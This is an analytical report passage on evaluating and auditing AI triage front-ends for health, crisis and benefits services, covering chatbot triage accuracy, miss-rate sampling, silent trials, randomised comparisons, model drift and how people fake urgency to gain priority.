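Results for physical illness are less reassuring. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 with 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. When the researchers asked all 150 questions again, 6% to 15% of the answers, depending on the model, were clinically inconsistent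 with the first ones, so two people with the same symptoms can get different advice from the same chatbot.

Older symptom checkers, which mostly follow fixed rules, make mistakes too. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the NHS 111 online checker missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, though it recommended a call with a nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five but were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five cases are far too few to decide which is safer.

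Caution works against a front-end meant to reduce demand. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, models with an ordinary prompt recognised only 13% of the cases suitable for self-care. A prompt based on how people make decisions in real life raised this to 30%. Clow and Hope write that 40% of people who go to a GP or A&E could be served elsewhere. If the NHS App tool recognised self-care cases as rarely as these models did, it would divert few of them, and it might send in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The tool may well do better, but a pilot should measure this.

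### When members of the public type the questions

Researchers wrote or used software to generate nearly all the messages in these tests. Few people in a crisis write messages as long or complete as the psychiatric ones, which had a median length of 564 words and had to include every fact needed to judge urgency.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being at home with one of ten medical problems. Each participant named illnesses that might be responsible and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

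| | Named a relevant illness | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used chatbots, but was better at naming a relevant illness. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out facts the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models mentioned a relevant illness in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers.

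The models' replies could also change with small differences in wording. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas someone who is really ill can check how their arm feels but may be too frightened or confused to describe it well. Still, better medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem, because the old models already contained far more of it than their users got out of them.

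Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with software that played the patients. The models scored better with these simulated patients than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. A vendor that has tested its product only on simulated patients should therefore test it on real people before launch. After each conversation, it could ask the person what they would do next.

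*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) invited 5,960 US users of the Google Health App to talk to one of three chatbots before a medical appointment. Those who used the two versions designed for the task more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The study did not test triage. Participants were already preparing for a visit, so it can't show whether a chatbot helps people decide if they need one.

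### How general-purpose assistants respond to distress

People also tell chatbots about despair during conversations about other things. The assistant then has to infer distress that nobody has asked it to assess, and its developer has to decide what should happen next. OpenAI set out its approach in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) and in announcements the following month. The consequences of a false alarm would differ greatly among the responses it described.

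| Response | OpenAI's approach in 2025 | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a helpline | Brief annoyance |
| A different model | Sensitive conversations go to a slower reasoning model | A longer wait for the answer |
| Human review | Staff read conversations in which someone appears to be planning to harm others | A stranger reads a private conversation |
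| Alerting a contact | Parents with linked accounts may get a notification if a teenager seems to be in acute distress | Lost trust, or danger if the parent is the problem |

At this scale, even a very accurate detector would raise millions of false alarms. Medical Economics cites an estimate that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. A detector with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity would correctly flag about 543,000 of them and wrongly flag 24 million other people. Showing a helpline number to 24 million people who don't need it may be acceptable, but alerting their families would not be, so the threshold for alerting a contact should be much higher.

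Even a response as simple as showing a crisis line can be unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested when ChatGPT Health showed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the US suicide and crisis line. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of 16 others when the message also included normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to his risk of self-harm.

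Only four of the 14 versions of the seven suicidal scenarios ever triggered the banner. Three of the scenarios involved a specific method, which usually signals greater danger, and only one of their six versions triggered it. A missing banner doesn't mean that the chatbot ignored the danger, since it told the 27-year-old to see someone within 24–48 hours in all 32 responses, which the physicians considered acceptable. But without the banner, the chatbot gave no number to call for a person at risk that night.

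Developers can find this kind of fault cheaply by adding irrelevant details to a message and checking that the banner still appears.

### Letters to a benefits department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, has used software to scan incoming letters and emails for signs that the writer is vulnerable, so staff can deal with those cases sooner. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the department did not tell claimants it was using the software.

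This front-end can't be used to ask follow-up questions, since the department may receive only a letter. But if staff eventually read the unflagged letters too, the system only determines the reading order, and a false alarm means only that they read one letter early. The department can therefore use a low threshold for flagging letters as urgent.

The threshold can't be too low, however. Many people who write to a benefits department are ill, in debt or afraid of losing their income, so software that flagged every sign of hardship might put most of the post at the front of the queue. As with the Israeli crisis chats, the hard part is telling the most urgent cases from others that use much the same words. A letter that mentions an eviction next Tuesday should go ahead of a longer one about years of debt.

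## Auditing accuracy

A service that counts only the mistakes its staff notice will learn far more about false alarms than about missed cases, so an auditor has to search for the missed cases. When a benefits department's software wrongly flags an ordinary letter as urgent, a member of staff opens it and notices the mistake within minutes. If the software overlooks an eviction notice, the letter stays in the pile, and whoever reads it a fortnight later may not think to report an error.

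Testing should move from old records to live use in steps, because each step answers a question that the previous one can't.

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Test on old records | Whether the software can sort past cases |
| 2. Run it silently beside current practice | Whether it copes with today's messages, missing data and delays |
| 3. Read a sample of unflagged cases | How many urgent people it misses |
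| 4. Launch on one shift or at one site | How staff respond to its flags |
| 5. Compare with a control group | Whether urgent people get help sooner and come to less harm |
| 6. Keep measuring | Whether the results last |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart drugs, recommends much the same sequence. Few products complete it. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised.

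### Before anyone sees a result

The auditor should first write down the reference label, the method of analysis, and the number of missed cases that would stop the launch. If the auditor waits until the results are in, someone who wants the system to pass can usually find a definition under which it does.

Inconsistent definitions also make results hard to compare. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies of such tools in real use, none of which involved machine learning. Combining three of them gave an average safe triage rate of 91%, but the studies defined safety in incompatible ways, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%.

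Producing good labels takes a lot of work. In the study of Kaiser's nurses, Sax and colleagues reviewed more than 400 records in several rounds before the final check of 200 charts, revising their rules until clinicians agreed with over 90% of the computer's classifications. Because records still capture pain and social problems poorly, an auditor who uses such rules should also have clinicians read some cases in full.

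It helps to audit the software against a different label from the ones it learned to predict. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps Swedish ambulance dispatchers choose between waiting patients. They had trained it to predict four signs of need, including transport with lights and sirens and admission to hospital. They judged it by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which is calculated from the patient's vital signs when the crew arrives. A dispatcher's opinion can influence whether the ambulance uses its siren, but it doesn't change the patient's vital signs.

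The limit on missed cases should be a number of people, because percentages can make large numbers look small. Among the messages that the Crisis Message Detector's keyword filter discarded, a miss rate of 0.03% meant 28 missed crises in a month. A reasonable limit might be that no more than five urgent people a month wait over an hour because they weren't flagged. The right number depends on what happens to unflagged people, and it should be much lower if nobody ever reads their messages.

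Two people should label each case without seeing the software's answer or each other's. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when urgent cases are rare. Swaminathan and colleagues report that their labellers fully agreed on 92.8% of 300 random messages, but don't say how many of the 300 were crises. If two raters each marked 32% of messages as crises, the share in the study's labelled data, they would agree on about 56.5% of messages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be (0.928 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or 0.83, which is good. If each marked only 5%, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and the same 92.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.24, which is poor.

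A third rater can settle disagreements, but the auditor should keep the original labels and calculate the miss rate twice, first counting a case as urgent if either original rater labelled it urgent, then only if both did. If the system passes under one definition and fails under the other, the service needs to decide what it means by urgent before it buys a system.

### The silent run

In a silent trial, the software scores every new contact, but staff can't see the scores and the scores don't affect the queue. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a record from last year may include a blood pressure reading that a nurse entered an hour after the patient arrived. Software that relied on that reading would do worse with live patients, because it wouldn't be available yet. A silent trial also shows how often the software crashes, how long it takes to produce a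 score, and whether it flags 5% of people, as the vendor promised, or 20%.

An NHS evaluation of software for prioritising chest X-rays started by running the software silently. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the results helped the hospital trust choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case, the document explaining why the system is safe to use.

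Running the software silently can measure its accuracy only if someone establishes which patients were really urgent. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the software's output against a clinical standard on site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care, so the contract should specify who will label the cases and how.

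The trial must also last long enough. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, an auditor needs 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 119 truly urgent cases. Cerebral, which built the Crisis Message Detector, had about 17 crises a day, so a week would be enough. A general practice with one emergency a week would need more than two years, so it should pool its data with other practices.

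Running the software silently also raises an ethical problem, because somebody has to act if it flags a man with chest pain whom staff have overlooked. A clinician outside the team could check the silent flags every hour and step in when a person seems to be in danger. The clinician should record each intervention, since it changes what would otherwise have happened.

### Finding the people it missed

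In October 2022, the Crisis Message Detector's filter discarded 92,676 messages before the model scored the rest. A table in the paper lists 28 of the discarded messages (0.03%) as crises. A random sample of 1,000 discarded messages would contain 0.3 crises on average, and about three in four such samples would contain none.

A clean sample still sets a limit on how bad the problem could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no crisis in n random messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n clean checks, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. Here is what it would mean for the filter, which let through 529 crises:

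| Random messages read, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Crises that the filter could have discarded | Filter's sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 278 | 66% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 93 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 28 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9 | 98% |

A system could miss a third of crises even if its vendor reports that staff checked 1,000 unflagged messages and found nothing wrong.

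An auditor needs about 10,000 checks with no crises to put an upper bound of 0.03% on the crisis rate. If the true rate is 0.03%, a sample of that size will contain three crises on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. Finding even one would raise the number of checks needed to about 16,000.

Reading the discarded messages is practical when they are short. Half of them had 83 characters or fewer, so at ten seconds each, one person could read 10,000 in about 28 hours. If each check required a 15-minute review of a medical record, 10,000 checks would take 2,500 hours.

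An intermediate sample of about 3,300 discarded messages would contain one crisis on average, but it can mislead in either direction. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) works through the same situation for false alarms. Its arithmetic gives the auditor a 37% chance of finding no crisis and estimating the rate as zero, and a 26% chance of finding two or more and overestimating the rate at least twofold.

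*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of labels needed to estimate sensitivity is inversely proportional to the share of urgent cases. Crises made up 0.54% of all messages from Cerebral's patients, so finding 119 crises would require reading about 22,000 randomly chosen messages.

Sampling by risk score cuts the work. The auditor has a second model score the discarded messages, reads many of those with high scores and a few of those with low scores, and then weights the results to undo the imbalance. Each crisis found counts as one divided by the chance that the auditor would have picked that message. Suppose the 28 crises are spread as follows, which the auditor doesn't know:

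| Group by score | Messages | Crises | Messages read | Weight of each crisis found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Lowest | 82,676 | 2 | 1,000 | about 83 |

If the auditor finds 20 crises in the highest group, one in the middle and none in the lowest, the one in the middle counts as nine, and the estimate is 20 + 9 = 29. A random sample would need about 10,800 messages to match the average precision of these 3,000. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling equally from ten score groups reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Marchant and Rubinstein's method needs even fewer labels because it revises the sampling after each batch.

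Score sampling gives a better estimate but no guarantee. If a sample of 1,000 from the lowest group contains no crises, the group could still contain up to 248, and finding one in the sample would add 83 to the estimate. The second model should work differently from the one under audit. If both rely on the same English phrases, a crisis described in Spanish or in new slang will end up in the lowest group, where the auditor reads least.

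### Twenty-eight missed crises or four

The same paper's failure analysis lists only 4 crises among the discarded messages, the number that fits the filter's published sensitivity of 99.3%. An auditor should ask Cerebral:

1. Which messages make up the 28 and the 4, who labelled each one, and when? Staff may have found the other 24 after the analysis, or the table may contain an error.
2. Has anyone since read a sample of the discarded messages to look for crises?
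3. Which messages are in the dataset? The paper gives its size as 102,471 in some places and 120,471 in another.
4. How long did each person whom the system missed wait for a reply?

Swaminathan and colleagues relied on staff to report crises the system missed, because company policy requires staff to send every crisis message to a specialist. An auditor can test whether staff do report every crisis by checking a sample of messages. If the auditor finds 20 crises and staff had reported only 10 of them, staff are catching about half, and the true total is about twice what they reported. It may be even higher, because less obvious crises are harder for both staff and auditors to find.

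Auditors can't find an emergency by reading messages if the person didn't describe it. If someone writes only that they feel a bit off, then has a stroke that evening, anyone reading the message will think the system was right not to flag it. Where the law allows, the service should check all unflagged people against records of hospital admissions and deaths in the few days after their messages, and phone a random sample of those it can't trace.

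### The first live shifts

Even a thorough silent run can't show what staff will do with the flags. The first launch should cover one shift or one site, with someone still reading every unflagged message promptly. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live studies of clinical AI, covers this stage. The review of heart-drug software recommends checking whether staff find the system usable, when they overrule it, and whether they trust it too much.

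In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who could see the software's recommendation followed it 80.9% of the time. Dispatchers who couldn't see it chose the same patient 54.0% of the time. The software also marked each recommendation as high or low confidence. High-confidence recommendations were right more often (78.5% versus 67.4%), but dispatchers followed both kinds about equally. A silent run would have shown the difference in accuracy, but not how little dispatchers would use the confidence marking.

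### Measuring waits and harm

A system can rank people well without getting anyone treated sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes a trial with 93,326 X-rays in which AI moved suspicious images up the radiologists' queue on randomly chosen days. The AI was also available on the other days, so the trial isolated the effect of reordering the queue. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan, the next main test, was 53 days in both groups, and to a cancer diagnosis it was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that chance could explain.

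The AI saved only 13 hours in a process that took weeks, because most of the waiting came after the report. An auditor should therefore measure the time from first contact to the action that helps the person, such as a conversation with a counsellor or the first dose of a drug. As in the simulation, the auditor should report results separately for urgent people with a flag, urgent people without one, and everyone else. The results should include how many people in each group got worse or left while waiting. The reference label, not the flag, should determine who counts as urgent.

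### Choosing a comparison

Before-and-after comparisons, such as those of TriageGO and the Crisis Message Detector, are the easiest to run, but other changes can be mistaken for an effect of the software. Taking many measurements over time accounts for trends that had already begun, but other changes can still distort the result. *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children* used that design at health facilities in Kenya and Uganda. Changes in the time to intravenous antimicrobials were inconsistent between sites and were affected by many other features of the health systems. Deaths fell, but the triage tool was introduced together with a programme to improve care, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

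In a staggered rollout, several sites adopt the software at different times, ideally in random order. Sites that haven't started yet show what would have happened without the software, so a flu epidemic that hits all the sites at once won't be mistaken for an effect of it. The design needs more than a handful of sites. Three sites can start in only six possible orders, so even the most favourable pattern would have a one-in-six chance of arising from the order alone.

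Randomising individual people can exaggerate the benefit when they share a queue. If only half the callers are eligible for priority, each eligible caller who moves up pushes others back, including those in the comparison group. Randomising whole days avoids most of this problem, provided the queue clears overnight. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that the X-ray trial randomised weekdays.

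Spangler and colleagues randomised individual dispatch decisions. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. The computer then randomly either showed which patient had the highest risk score or hid the scores. The trial covered 1,245 such decisions. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), or one tied for highest, in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, so the software nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

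The evidence is fragile, however. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.63, and the researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 decisions. They acknowledge that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have pressed the button again when the computer hid the scores. Of the 350 decisions the researchers excluded for breaking the protocol, 200 had started in the control group. Anyone who copies this design should keep each decision in the group it was first assigned to. The trial measured whether the sickest patient went first, but it didn't measure whether this helped patients.

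### Tossing a coin between near-equal cases

A service can measure the benefit of priority itself by randomising the order of people whose urgency it can barely tell apart. It gives priority to everyone well above the threshold, to no one well below it, and at random to people in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) analyses this approach.

Suppose the helpline with one counsellor flags people at a risk of 10% or more, but tosses a coin for anyone between 8% and 12%. Those who win the toss wait about 6 minutes and those who lose wait about 64. If 4% of the winners and 6% of the losers need emergency care within a day, the extra hour of waiting raises this group's risk of needing it by 2 percentage points. This difference is a direct measure of urgency, which no reference label provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the service would need about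 1,900 people in each group. If 5% of its 216 daily callers fell in that risk range, this would take about a year.

Randomly choosing which borderline cases get priority can show whether the urgency threshold is in the right place. If the people who don't get priority do just as well as those who do, the service can raise the threshold and shorten the wait for the most urgent people. Because the experiment includes only borderline cases, it can't show how much a person in obvious danger gains from going first. It is easier to justify than randomising everyone, because the service has little reason to put one borderline person ahead of another, but it still needs approval from an ethics committee and a maximum wait for those who don't get priority.

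### Drift and updates

Software can become less accurate after launch even if nobody alters it, because the people who write in, the words they use and the way staff keep records all change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of oversight after launch, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

Some warning signs need no labels, so a service can check them daily: the share of people flagged, the share of empty fields, and the distribution of scores. But these can stay steady while the software starts to miss a new kind of emergency, so the service also needs to label a small sample of unflagged cases every week, chosen partly by score and partly at random.

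Accuracy can look unstable when it is measured on few cases. The Crisis Message Detector's daily sensitivity varied between 89% and 100%, but with about 17 crises a day, two misses are enough to lower it to about 89%. Weekly totals are more informative. The model missed 13 crises in October, or about three a week. At that rate, chance alone would produce eight or more misses in only about 1% of weeks, so eight misses in a week would be a sensible trigger for an investigation.

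The Swedish trial's monitoring committee tracked how closely risk scores matched patients' NEWS results. It suspected early on that the match was declining, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They updated it again when the second site joined in June 2024, and found no steady decline after the updates.

An update can introduce new mistakes even if average accuracy improves. Before switching, the service should run the old and new versions silently on the same messages and have clinicians read the cases that change rank, starting with those that move down. It should also record which version produced each score. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should forbid changes without notice, because otherwise the version in use may not be the one that was audited.

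### What an outside auditor needs

Cerebral doesn't release its patient-level data because of privacy laws, so outside readers of the paper can't find out whether the filter missed 4 crises or 28. Spangler and colleagues have published their prediction software and analysis scripts, which lets others check the method even without the patients' records. An auditor working for the service or a regulator needs more than either:

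- every contact in the period, including unflagged people and those who left before anyone answered;
- the original message, score, threshold and software version for each contact, with the times of arrival and first response;
- staff overrides, complaints, incident reports and whatever the service knows about later outcomes;
- each rater's separate labels and the instructions they followed;
- a private copy of the live version, to run test messages through it without disturbing the queue.

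The auditor should draw the sample, because a vendor that chooses which unflagged cases to hand over can leave out the worst ones. To protect privacy, the auditor can read the messages on the service's computers and take away only counts. The contract should let the auditor publish those counts, including the number of people in urgent need the system missed.

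## Finding and discouraging faked urgency

Once people learn that certain answers get them seen sooner, some will give those answers whether or not they are true. Accuracy tests on old messages don't account for this change, because people wrote those messages before the software started ranking their problems.

### What a false claim gains

On the helpline with one counsellor and nine arrivals an hour, 10% of people are urgent, and the front-end has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. When everyone is honest, flagged people wait 6.4 minutes on average and unflagged people wait 64. If 30% of the non-urgent people learn what to write and always get a flag, the front-end flags 0.81 urgent people, 2.43 fakers and, by mistake, 0.57 honest non-urgent people each hour. The flagged part of the load, r1, rises from 0.162 to 0.381, so flagged people wait 5.4 / 0.619 = 8.7 minutes on average and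 unflagged people wait 87.

| Non-urgent people who fake | Flagged wait (min) | Unflagged wait (min) | Average urgent wait (min) | Time a flag saves (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 64 | 12.2 | 58 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 71 | 13.4 | 64 |
| 30% | 8.7 | 87 | 16.6 | 78 |
| 60% | 13.5 | 135 | 25.6 | 121 |
| All | 49.5 | 495 | 94.1 | 446 |

If every non-urgent person fakes, an honest urgent person whom the system misses waits over eight hours, because almost everybody else goes first. The average wait for urgent people is then longer than the 54 minutes everyone would wait without triage. But until about 89% of non-urgent people fake, urgent people still wait less on average with the front-end than without triage.

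The last column is a reason to act early against faking, because each faker makes the queue longer for people without a flag, which makes a flag more valuable to the next person. Haviv and Winter (2020), in *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue*, describe the same effect among customers who can buy priority. For a range of prices, their model has two stable outcomes, one where nobody buys priority and one where everybody does.

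In a free service, conscience or fear of embarrassment may still keep people from faking urgency. Suppose people will lie only if a flag saves them more than 70 minutes. If fewer than about 20% of the non-urgent people fake, a flag saves less than that and faking dies out, but above 20% it saves more and faking spreads. The change would be more gradual in practice, because people differ in their scruples and seldom know how long the queue is, but a small rise in faking can still lead to more.

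### How often it happens

There is little direct evidence on whether patients fake urgency when they use front-ends. In 2017, NHS commissioning groups in north-west London dropped a plan to try Babylon's symptom checker, according to The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot*. The groups had hoped it would direct people with minor problems to a pharmacist or to self-care. But focus groups suggested that people would use it mainly to get a GP appointment faster, and that some might overstate their symptoms to game it. The board's minutes recorded that this "significantly reduced the intended benefit".

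An earlier version of the board's report had said that the scheme reached a full test. Babylon called that version "factually incorrect and deeply misleading". It said that no pilot took place, that nobody signed an agreement for one, and that the eventual decision was not to fund it. In the statement The Independent printed, Babylon did not deny what the focus groups had said, and a spokesperson for the commissioning groups confirmed that some people had said they would try to use the app to get an appointment quicker. The number of people who said this is unknown, and they were predicting how they would use an app they had not used.

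Rog's account of patients who claimed warning signs they didn't have comes from a system in daily use, but she gives no numbers and doesn't explain how her practice found out the claims were false. She also describes patients who give hardly any detail when they answer the practice's questions, get a routine appointment, and then send a new request complaining that it should have been urgent.

In *English general practice in a period of change*, participants said they had exaggerated the urgency of a problem to avoid waiting, and patients at some practices described waits of three to six weeks for a non-urgent appointment. A patient interviewed for *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions* said she had to "kind of bend" the form. She said that writing that she was having a hard time seemed to get her a doctor's appointment, though what she wrote may well have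 been true. These interviews show that some patients exaggerate, but not how many do or by how much.

### Better-measured cases

The evidence is much better for organ transplants and welfare payments, which leave records that investigators can check. In most of these cases, professionals made the inflated claims, not the people in need.

Until March 2002, US liver patients in intensive care had priority over all others. A reform then based priority on blood tests. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4% after the reform, although the average patient was slightly sicker. The fall was much larger in areas where several hospitals competed for the same livers (26.8% to 14.1%) than in areas with only one transplant centre (13.8% to 10.4%). Snyder also cites press reports that some patients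 listed as being in intensive care at one Chicago hospital spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when staff located a liver.

Snyder found no evidence that the livers went to the wrong people. Each hospital apparently moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the inflated claims largely cancelled out, but patients spent many unnecessary days in expensive beds. Inflated claims to a front-end can't be relied on to cancel out, because that happens only if everyone inflates about equally. People who have never heard that exaggerating helps would fall behind.

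In October 2018, a new system sorted patients on the US heart transplant list into six levels, with status 1 the most urgent. Patients on a balloon pump, a device inside the aorta that helps a weak heart, could now reach status 2 if they also met strict criteria. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of these pumps to support patients until a transplant rose by more than 300%. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that patients with any of three rarer kinds of heart disease mostly joined the list at status 4 but received their hearts at status 2, apparently because of the pumps. Nobody lied about the pumps, but the rule treated a doctor's choice of treatment as a sign of urgency, and doctors changed the treatment. A front-end that gave priority to anyone who had already called an ambulance would similarly encourage people to call one.

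Hospitals can also ask for a higher status than a patient's test results justify. The patient gets it at once, and a regional board reviews the request later. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,269 patients whose hospitals made such requests between 2018 and 2023. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Of the patients, 2,087 (25.2%) received a heart before the board had the paperwork, including 115 who had a request that a board later denied.

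Ahn and colleagues estimate that 7,381 other candidates could have received one of those 115 hearts, and that 117 of them died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. The 115 transplants can't have caused all 117 of these outcomes, since 115 hearts could have helped at most 115 people.

A high approval rate doesn't mean that most requests were dishonest, either. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions died less often while waiting in statuses 1 and 2, and more often in statuses 3 and 4, than patients who met the standard criteria for the same status. It concluded that the exceptions put patients at roughly the right level.

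Germany's liver transplant scandal, which became public in 2012, began with an anonymous phone call about a clinic in Göttingen. Rehsmann (2023), in *A revealing scandal*, reports that auditors found falsified records in 75% of the Göttingen cases they investigated and manipulation in 32% of those at another clinic. Some of the falsified records listed patients as being on dialysis, which made their cases look more urgent. A surgeon whom Rehsmann interviewed partly blamed vanity, because colleagues judged one another by how many transplants they did. Courts acquitted the Göttingen surgeon because tampering with such data was not then a crime.

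Auditors then examined all 24 German liver programmes and found signs of systematic, deliberate misstatements at four, according to *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* by DRZE, a German bioethics centre. DRZE also links the scandal to a fall in donations. In the first half of 2013, 459 people donated organs after death, compared with 548 to 667 in the same period of earlier years. If the link is real, the manipulation left fewer organs for honest patients all over the country.

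The largest dataset comes from Colombia, where the government scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with scores of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records covering about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997, local officials learned the formula, and scores began to cluster at or just below 47, with a sharp drop above it. Scores calculated from household surveys of the same period, which asked similar questions but did not determine benefits, showed no such drop.

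Camacho and Conover put more weight on politicians who wanted votes than on poor families lying, although there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. The jump was larger in towns with close mayoral elections, and apparently smaller where more people read newspapers. In a triage service, a receptionist might similarly type "chest pain" to get a distressed caller an appointment, so an audit should record who entered each answer.

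### Making honesty the better choice

A shop could charge for priority and let people decide what their time is worth, but public services rarely can. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, explain that a planner who allocates something once and can't take payments generally can't both give people a reason to be honest and serve whoever would benefit most. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) reviews research on two other tools, which are checking claims and relying on situations in which a false claim burdens the person making it even if nobody checks. Every version of either tool also burdens honest people to some extent.

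**Claims with natural consequences.** When Rog's patients invented warning signs to get an urgent GP appointment, the practice directed them to A&E. This deters fakers, who don't want to spend the afternoon in A&E, without deterring people with real emergencies, who do want to be there. However, honest people who misread a question or panic also go to A&E for nothing, and the staff there have to see everybody.

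The same approach can silence people in real danger if they fear the consequence. A person with suicidal thoughts may want to talk but dread a visit from the police. *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions* reports that young people raised their questionnaire scores to qualify for mental health support but understated their risk. A crisis line that sent an ambulance after every mention of a suicide plan might receive fewer true reports as well as fewer false ones.

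**Checking before or after.** Dai and colleagues point out that a planner can refuse a false claim only by checking it first, because the planner can't take back what the person has already received. The 115 hearts are an extreme example. Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests in advance, as the US liver system does. National review there reduced approvals without affecting deaths on the waiting list. Advance review does cause delay. In the heart study, 1.1% of patients died or became too ill while their applications were still on the way to the board, even though they had their higher status throughout.

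A front-end can check some claims in seconds, for instance by looking up whether someone who claims to take insulin has a prescription for it. If a check would take longer than the patient can safely wait, staff should act as though the claim were true and check it afterwards.

**Random checks.** Checking everyone takes too much time, but occasional checks don't work unless a lie has some further consequence. On the helpline, a flag saves 58 minutes when nobody else is faking. If a faker who fails a check merely loses the flag, lying costs nothing and sometimes pays. Suppose staff also make that person wait an extra 60 minutes, and check a share q of flagged people. Lying stops paying when

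60q > 58(1 − q)

which means checking about half of them. If the checks wrongly reject one genuine emergency in 20, the helpline would punish a truly urgent person roughly every other day. The checks would also slow everything down. If the counsellor spent one minute on each, the average wait for everybody would rise from 54 minutes to about 63, because the service is already so near its capacity.

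A service that deals with the same people repeatedly can check far fewer of their claims. Dai and colleagues model a planner who gives one item per round to one of K claimants over T rounds. The planner can audit winners afterwards but can't punish them directly, so the audits deter lying through their effect on later rounds. The total loss from giving items to the wrong claimant stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T. A million rounds would need about twice as many audits as a thousand.

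However, the guarantee weakens quickly as claimants are added. The limit on audits grows with the cube of the number of claimants, K, so doubling K raises the limit eightfold, and for a practice with 14,000 patients the guarantee is almost worthless. The model suits a small, fixed group that makes claims repeatedly, such as transplant centres, which Germany's inspectors now visit without needing a specific suspicion. Most people who contact a crisis line do so once and anonymously, so they have no later rounds to worry about.

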